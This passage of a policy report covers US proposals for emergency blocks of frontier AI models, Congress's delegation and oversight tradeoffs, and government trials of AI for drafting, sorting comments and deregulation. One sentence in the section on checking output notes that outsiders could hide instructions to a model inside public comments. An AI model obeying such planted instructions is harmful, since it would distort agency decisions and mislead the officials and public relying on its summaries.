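| Outside assessors | Need a license, which the department can revoke | Register and certify themselves |

Under the House bill, the secretary could block a model on a preliminary judgment, without warning the developer if the danger was too close to allow for a warning. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request. The secretary could then issue a final order lasting 90 days and renew it repeatedly, with a new finding each time. Courts could hear only constitutional claims against the block until the final order, so a company with any other claim might wait up to 45 days for a judge.

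Anthropic's draft reverses the order, because no block would take effect until a judge agreed. The judge would also have to consider how a block would harm the developer, users and the public. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) cites a critic who noted that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse, and that courts already act quickly on urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Mowshowitz (2026) answers in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that those dangers are ordinary, while a mistake with frontier AI might be permanent. Mowshowitz would therefore let the government block a model first and argue about it afterward.

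This dispute depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Blocking first is better if:

p × D > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the chance that the model is dangerous, D is the average harm from leaving a dangerous model available for another day, and C is the daily cost of blocking a safe one. If D is $1 billion and C is $50 million, blocking first is better whenever p is above about 5 percent.

The rule does not account for the harm done if officials threaten to block models to punish a company. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote its draft to protect itself after the executive branch targeted it. The House bill would offer some protection by making its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, but officials could still give a different reason.

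The proposals also differ in how well they could adapt. The House bill would let Commerce set standards for safety plans and assessors. The department could also raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power. According to Hashim, Anthropic's draft would not let Commerce set standards for assessors or for safe models, so stronger federal rules would need another act of Congress. When Anthropic endorsed California's AI safety law, SB 53, in 2025, it argued that regulators should be able to update rules as the technology changes.

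Both proposals would override state rules on safety disclosures, outside assessments and incident reports, while leaving states free to protect children. The June version of the House bill would have overridden these rules for only three years, as Roll Call reported, but the July version has no end date. Anthropic's draft would also stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. After safety advocates objected, the company promised to rewrite its section on state laws, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

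### More decisions to supervise

Delegation can move the backlog from Congress to an agency, as it partly did after Dodd-Frank. The House bill would give a new Commerce official 180 days to write three sets of rules, but the usual White House reviews and public comment period alone can take 240 days. The official would also have to hire staff and license assessors before most of the system could work. The emergency power could be ready sooner because it does not depend on those rules.

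Supervision also takes attention. Suppose that Congress delegates ten decisions every two years, and that overseeing each one takes a tenth as much time per Congress as making a decision. After four Congresses, supervising the 40 delegated decisions would take as much time as making four new ones, which is all the capacity Congress had for AI.

Congress can oversee agencies with less effort by relying on complaints. In 1984, McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished "police patrols", in which legislators regularly inspect an agency's work, from "fire alarms", in which they wait for affected people to report a problem. Fire alarms need much less attention, but they work poorly when nobody outside the agency can see the problem. Companies would complain if Commerce blocked a safe model, but the public might never learn that it had failed to block a dangerous one.

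According to Dovis, Kirpalani and Sublet, the usual case for delegation is that agencies act faster than a polarized legislature, though with less direct control. Reporting duties restore some of that control. The House bill would require the secretary to send Congress each emergency order within three days and a report at least twice a year. Legislators would learn when the secretary used the power, but not which orders the secretary decided against. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office to report yearly on whether there are enough assessors and whether they are independent of the AI industry.

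A veto would be stronger, but since the 1983 ruling Congress has generally needed either the president's signature or two-thirds of both chambers to overturn an executive decision. That is a weak check on a secretary who is carrying out the president's wishes. Congress could instead make orders expire on a set date unless it approves them. This would protect companies from abuse, but a deadlock in Congress could let an order lapse and allow a dangerous model to be released.

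Expiry dates involve a similar tradeoff. If a whole delegation expires, legislators get a chance to correct a bad one, but they can also lose the protection against drift that delegation provides in Callander and Krehbiel's model, because the side that gains from drift can refuse to renew the delegation. The House bill puts expiry dates on individual orders instead, so the secretary would have to keep justifying each block, but Congress would not have to renew the power to impose blocks.

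## Using AI to draft, review and analyse policy

Delegation gives part of a legislature's work to someone else, whereas AI could help legislators, their staff and officials finish the same work sooner. A language model can draft a bill in minutes, but much of the time it takes to pass a law is spent bargaining and waiting for votes.

### Only some steps get faster

Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much a whole process speeds up when one part of it does:

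overall speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of total time that the improved step takes, and s is how many times faster that step becomes. If drafting and analysis take 30 percent of the time and become ten times faster, the whole process becomes about 1.37 times as fast. Making them instant would raise this to only 1.43. To double the overall speed, AI would have to shorten steps that take at least half of the time.

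In Congress, drafting probably takes a small share of the time, because most bills spend their time waiting for a committee chair, a floor slot or 60 votes. AI could save agencies more time. The rules that GAO examined in 2009 took about four years on average, and the White House reviews, the comment period and the final wait account for roughly 300 days at most. If AI made everything else ten times faster, a four-year rule would take about 14 months. That is an upper limit on the time saved, since everything else includes negotiations with other agencies.

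A small gain in speed can still matter when decisions arrive almost as fast as Congress can settle them. In the backlog model, if Congress can settle four AI decisions per term and receives 3.6, the average wait is five years. Working 1.37 times as fast would cut that to about one year. If ten decisions arrived per term, however, the backlog would still grow by 4.5 per term at the faster speed.

The value of s also has to account for the time spent checking and repairing the AI's work. Suppose an official needs ten days to write an analysis. If AI produces one in an hour and the official needs five days to check it, the step is only about twice as fast. If checking and repairs take 12 days, the step is slower than it was without AI.

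### Sorting comments with Consult

The UK government has published unusually detailed tests of Consult, a tool that sorts responses to public consultations by theme. Departments hold 500 to 600 consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses, and officials or contractors have to read the responses and count how often each argument appears. *Consult Evaluation* (2025), by the Incubator for AI, the government team that built Consult, explains how the tool does this job. Consult suggests a list of themes for each question, officials edit and approve the list, and a language model then assigns each response to one or more themes.

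The team uses an F1 score to compare the themes Consult assigns with those human reviewers choose. The score is high when Consult finds most of a reviewer's themes and adds few others, and a perfect match scores 1. If Consult assigns themes A and B and the reviewer chooses A, B and C, the score is 0.8.

| Consultation | Size | Consult and reviewers | Two sets of reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures (Scotland) | Over 2,000 responses | 0.76 | Not measured |
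| Water industry | Over 50,000 responses | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 87,738 answers reviewed | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The Scottish figure comes from the UK government's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, and the water figures from the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. In the benefits test, correcting Consult's choices hardly changed the ranking of themes by how common they were. Themes moved half a place on average, and only four of 140 moved more than two.

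These results look better than human performance, but the benefits test had a weakness because reviewers saw Consult's choices before deciding whether to change them. They left 73 percent unchanged, while two reviewers who worked separately gave identical answers 65 percent of the time. If two people each independently leave the same draft alone 73 percent of the time, both will leave it alone only 53 percent of the time, so they will tend to match the draft more often than they match each other, even if the draft is mediocre. A fairer test would have people choose themes without seeing Consult's answers.

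The announcement about the water consultation makes a different kind of unequal comparison. It reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts 83 percent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55 percent of the time. This comparison favours Consult, because it could match either group, while each group could match only the other.

The tool clearly saves labor. It sorted the 50,000 water responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. If 22 hours is their combined time, it averages about 1.6 seconds per response, so they can only have checked a sample. In the benefits test, the median check took 19 seconds. At that speed, checking every water response would take more than 260 hours.

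The UK government's best-known figure, 75,000 working days saved each year, is a projection equal to 150 days for each of 500 consultations. The government says that by 2026 Consult had supported 38 consultations in ten departments and saved tens of thousands of hours. The Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* tells officials that the team cannot take on new consultations but is planning a wider release in 2027.

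Faster sorting does not make policy much faster. If sorting takes three months of a three-year process, making it instant would shorten the whole process by only about 8%.

### Do officials work faster with AI?

Trials of general-purpose assistants have had mixed results. In late 2024, about 20,000 British officials used Microsoft's Copilot for three months and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6 percent of their working time.

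People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. The developers in METR's early-2025 experiment thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but they had taken 19 percent longer. Britain's Department for Business and Trade avoided part of this problem by observing some tasks directly. In its evaluation, published in August 2025, Copilot users summarized reports faster and better than other staff, but were slower and less accurate at analyzing spreadsheets. They also made slides faster, but the slides were worse. The department found no solid evidence that Copilot had made it more productive.

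Another British comparison shows that AI can save a smaller share of time on a whole job than on one step. In 2025, the Behavioural Insights Team, a research company that began inside the British government, had two researchers review the evidence on the same question, one with AI and one without. The researcher using AI spent 56 percent less time on analysis and synthesis, but only 23 percent less time overall. With one researcher on each side, some of the difference may be due to the researchers rather than AI.

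These trials used models that are now well out of date, so officials would probably gain more today. Nobody can say how much more without new trials that measure finished work.

### Writing and cutting American rules

The US Department of Transportation has much more ambitious plans. In December 2025, it showed more than 100 employees how Google's Gemini could write regulations, ProPublica reported. The presenter expected AI to do 80 to 90 percent of the work. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told colleagues, "We want good enough." He wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and thought Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to write the draft.

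These are targets. The document that Gemini produced at the demonstration seemed to be missing the text of the regulation. The department had used AI to draft one aviation rule, which was still unpublished when ProPublica reported the plan. Even a draft that met the 30-day target could then spend 300 days in reviews, public comment and the final wait, plus the time to answer the comments.

AI can write a plausible draft that gets the policy wrong. In *AI-Generated Regulation*, Raso (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, a proposed rule on refunds for late baggage and the public comments on it, and asked it to write the final version. About half of the 29 or so comments came from airlines. The actual final rule required a refund when a bag on a domestic flight was more than 12 hours late, but Claude chose 18 hours, and every major change it recommended favored the airlines. When Raso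 gave it only four comments, two from each side, it went back to 12 hours. Agencies are supposed to weigh the arguments in comments, not count how many people make them. Newer models may well do better, but an agency would have to repeat this kind of test to find out.

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team once headed by Elon Musk, planned to examine about 200,000 federal regulations with AI and eliminate half of them by January 2026, according to CDO Magazine's *DOGE's "Deregulation" AI Tool Aims to Slash 50% of Federal Regulations* (2025).

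The results were far smaller. OIRA's *Regulatory Reform Results for Fiscal Year 2025* counts 646 deregulatory actions across the government in the administration's first eight months, of which 218 changed the federal code of regulations. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026) found that most of those 218 concerned obsolete programs, including tobacco programs that Congress had ended more than 20 years earlier. The comparison is rough, because one action can remove many rules and the count stops four months before DOGE's deadline. OIRA's summary does not mention AI, so the tools may have contributed little even to these cuts.

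Finding a rule to cut is easier than repealing it. To repeal a rule that is still in force, an agency usually has to justify the change, take comments and defend it in court, much as it did when it wrote the rule. Companies may also oppose the repeal of rules that keep out their competitors.

### Virginia and the United Arab Emirates

Virginia has cut many more requirements relative to its size, but it is unclear how much AI helped. In 2022, Governor Glenn Youngkin told agencies to cut their regulatory requirements by 25 percent. They had cut 26.8 percent by July 2025, when the state started using AI, according to the Office of the Governor of Virginia. The Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's *End of Administration Report* (2026) puts the final figure, six months later, at 35.7 percent. AI can therefore account for at most the last nine percentage points. Those cuts came more than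 twice as fast as the earlier ones, although agencies may have been preparing some of them before they began using AI.

Virginia's total is also hard to interpret because of how the state counted. Agencies got partial credit for making a requirement less strict. The housing department accounted for about 40 percent of the total reduction, and part of its share came from a cost estimate. The department calculated that changes to the building code saved $24,102 on a new house, compared this with the $93,870 that regulations were thought to add, and claimed a reduction of 25.7 percent.

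A start-up called Vulcan Technologies supplied the state's AI (VPM News, 2025). It compared each regulation with the law behind it, marked requirements the law did not demand, and looked for lighter rules in other states. Bull, in *AI-Empowered Regulatory Reform*, writes that it could also produce a very preliminary cost-benefit analysis in about 20 seconds and a fuller one in 15 to 20 minutes. Bull ran the office in charge of the project, so he has an interest in its success. Still, the choice of task seems sensible, because an official can reject a mistaken suggestion to cut a rule in a few minutes, and missing a bad rule leaves the state no worse off than before.

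The United Arab Emirates has made AI part of how it writes laws. In April 2025, its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which would connect the country's laws with court rulings and public services, track their effects and suggest changes. The government said AI would make lawmaking up to 70 percent faster.

By Amdahl's law, whether this target can be met depends on how much of the total time goes to steps that AI can shorten. If "70 percent faster" means 1.7 times the speed, those steps have to take at least 41 percent of the time. If it means 70 percent less time, they have to take at least 70 percent. Either might be possible in the UAE, where the rulers do not need an elected legislature to agree, but the same software would speed up Congress much less.

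### AI-drafted bills in the US House

In late summer 2026, The Next Web described a case in which AI seems to have slowed lawmaking down, drawing on Politico's interviews with eight current and former officials. Congressional staff and outside groups were using Claude and ChatGPT to write bills, then sending them to the House drafting office. A person who had advised the office on AI said its lawyers spent longer fixing these bills than they would have spent writing them from scratch.

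This is one anonymous person's judgment, and nobody has published timings, but the errors that other people described make it plausible. AI drafts cite the wrong parts of existing law. They may define a "state" as one of the 50 states and so accidentally leave out Washington, D.C., and tribal nations. They also confuse tax credits, deductions, exclusions and grants. A lawyer who receives a finished draft has to work out which of its details anyone intended, whereas one who starts from scratch can ask what the member of Congress wants.

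AI can save one person time and take more time from another. Suppose a lawyer needs 10 hours to write a bill and 12 to repair an AI draft. If a fifth of requests arrive as AI drafts, the lawyer's average work per bill rises by only 4 percent. But if the lawyer was already busy 80 percent of the time and requests arrive at random, the average time from request to completion rises by about 24 percent, a delay that the staffer who saved an afternoon with ChatGPT would not see.

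The 72 percent rise in requests in the first 60 days of 2025 did not last, so it does not show that AI has flooded the office with requests. In the testimony that gave the figure, Burke did not attribute the rise to AI, and mentioned AI only as a technology the office was trying to understand. In March 2026, Burke said that the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload", and that text drafted outside the office often takes much longer to review, whether a person or AI wrote it. So far, AI may have made requests harder to handle without greatly increasing their number.

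Neither chamber is known to have voted on a bill written entirely by AI, so the drafting office seems to be catching the worst problems.

Congress has been slower to give its own staff approved tools. According to Wilson, whose organization trains congressional staff to use AI, approval of a new tool can take more than a year, and some requests never get a formal answer. The Congressional Research Service has tested AI summaries of bills for years but still has thousands of bills without a summary. The head of the Library of Congress, which houses the service, said it could not accept a single invented fact or bad citation. Wilson replies that no AI system can meet that standard. For a bill that nobody has summarized, the alternative to an AI summary that may contain a mistake is no summary at all.

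### Comments and amendments by machine

People can also use software to give legislatures and agencies more work. In 2015, the Italian senator Roberto Calderoli used an algorithm to generate about 82 million amendments to a constitutional reform, mostly by varying its wording. Reading one per second without a break would have taken more than two and a half years. The Senate's president refused to consider nearly all of them, and the Senate passed the reform in October.

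That worked because the amendments were obviously trivial. A language model could write thousands that differ in substance, and the president of a chamber would find it harder to reject them without seeming to silence the opposition. Limiting how many amendments each member can propose would be easier to defend, but it would also restrict members with serious proposals.

Agencies usually cannot limit the number of public comments they receive. When the Federal Communications Commission repealed its net neutrality rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had submitted 7.7 million with simple software. Language models make fake comments harder to recognize. In 2019, Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early model to send about 1,000 comments on an Idaho health program, more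 than half of the total. People who tried to distinguish them from human comments did no better than chance. Weiss then told the government and withdrew them.

A more recent campaign may have affected a decision. In 2025, opponents of rules on gas appliances used an AI-powered service to send more than 20,000 comments to the air-quality regulator for the Los Angeles area. When the regulator's staff contacted a few of the supposed authors, some said they knew nothing about the comments. The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5. The rules would have passed if two of the seven had voted the other way, though this does not prove that the comments changed anyone's vote.

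Agencies can respond with AI of their own. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already has a tool that judges whether each commenter supports or opposes a proposed rule, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026) describes documents that say another tool, SweetREX, processed over 100,000 comments in less than half an hour. Such tools remove much of the reading, but counting supporters and opponents rewards whoever sends the most comments. It would be safer to have the AI group near-identical comments and list each distinct argument once.

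### Too slow or too fast

Governments that avoid AI would struggle to keep up with this automated pressure, but careless adoption could lead to worse decisions. Forethought argues that governments have to take both dangers seriously. A government that falls far behind cannot properly supervise companies that use AI throughout their business, and may have to rely on them to explain the technology. Rushing may put unreliable systems in charge of important work, or give whoever controls those systems hidden influence over policy. It may also push rival governments to hurry.

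The argument's most useful point is that agencies that delay adopting AI are more likely to have to rush later. An agency that has made little use of AI may have to automate during a crisis, with less time for testing and fewer employees who understand the systems. It may also have less bargaining power if only a few companies make the best models by then.

Two American cases partly support this. The House approves new tools slowly, but its staff use AI anyway. After critics noticed an AI-written summary of one of her amendments, Representative Anna Paulina Luna said that most staff use AI. Slow approval may have left them using it with less training and oversight. The Transportation Department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys, when it planned to let Gemini write most of its rules. It had fewer people to check drafts just as it hoped to produce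 more of them. But the hurry there came from political leaders who wanted speed, not from a crisis after years of delay.

Forethought recommends steps that help with both dangers, such as hiring technical staff, modernizing data systems and speeding up purchases of products that another agency has already checked. It also recommends keeping trained people ready to take over if an automated system fails.

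It also proposes separating the officials who buy AI from those who regulate it. Congress does both, spending nine-tenths of its AI budget with OpenAI, according to The Next Web, while it considers laws that would bind the company. A government that relies on one supplier could also lose an essential tool in a dispute like the one between the Trump administration and Anthropic. Wilson suggests that congressional agencies test at least two products before they commit to either.

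### Checking the output

*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) argues that agencies can use AI safely only as fast as people can check its work. Ascher would rule out tasks in which checking takes as much effort as doing the work. For example, a lawyer can easily check a model's conclusion that a rule agrees with one court decision, but would have to redo the research to check that the rule agrees with every relevant decision.

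Summaries of public comments are a borderline case. The only sure way to know that a summary is complete is to read all the comments. But an agency could test the model on the comments for an old rule and compare the result with what its staff found at the time. Mistakes matter because courts can strike down a rule if the agency ignored important comments. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, quotes an appeals court's warning that officials may break the law by relying on "severely skewed staff summaries". A skewed AI summary could presumably cause the same problem.

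Better models will make fewer mistakes, but people may also check them less carefully. Suppose a model makes a serious error in one draft out of 10 and reviewers catch 90 percent of them. Then one draft in 100 goes out with a serious error. If a better model makes an error in one draft out of 50, but reviewers trust it more and catch only 30 percent, the rate rises to 1.4 in 100. An agency could test for this by adding deliberate errors to some drafts and counting how many its reviewers find.

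Software can do some of the checking too. The House already has a tool that shows how a bill would change existing law, and it reports an error when it cannot place a change with confidence. Such tools should be good at catching wrong citations, but they cannot determine whether a member wanted a tax credit or a deduction.

Some failures have little to do with the quality of the model. In 2025, DOGE staff asked ChatGPT to say in under 120 characters whether each humanities grant related to diversity, equity and inclusion, according to Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026). They used the answers to justify canceling grants. Tech Policy Press reported that a court later ruled these classifications were legally the government's own. A more accurate model would have followed the same instructions more accurately. Officials could similarly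 tell a model to disregard public comments that mention race, and outsiders could hide instructions to the model in a comment.

If agencies published their prompts, people could see what officials had asked for. Now, they often cannot tell whether officials used AI at all. The legal scholar Bridget Dooling points out that agencies do not acknowledge using AI for specific rules, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), which summarizes her paper. Anyone who wanted to challenge a rule because an agency used AI for it would not know which rule to challenge.

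### Could AI help people agree?

Most of these tools speed up writing and reading, but Congress's main obstacle on AI is probably disagreement. A tool that helped legislators find a compromise could shorten the slowest steps. Forethought imagines software that collects the views of many groups, identifies possible compromises and checks whether they conflict with existing law.

Some early evidence suggests that AI can help with this work. In a 2024 study in *Science*, researchers at Google DeepMind had a language model write statements that small groups of British people could all support on divisive questions, such as immigration. The model based each statement on the participants' opinions and revised it after they criticised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and their views became less divided after the discussion.

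The participants had nothing to lose by compromising, whereas a senator who accepts a reasonable compromise on frontier models could lose a primary election over it. Legislators who want a deal may also hide what they would accept, because revealing it would weaken their position. They might tell an AI mediator more if they trusted it to keep their answers secret, but each party would then have to trust whoever ran the model.
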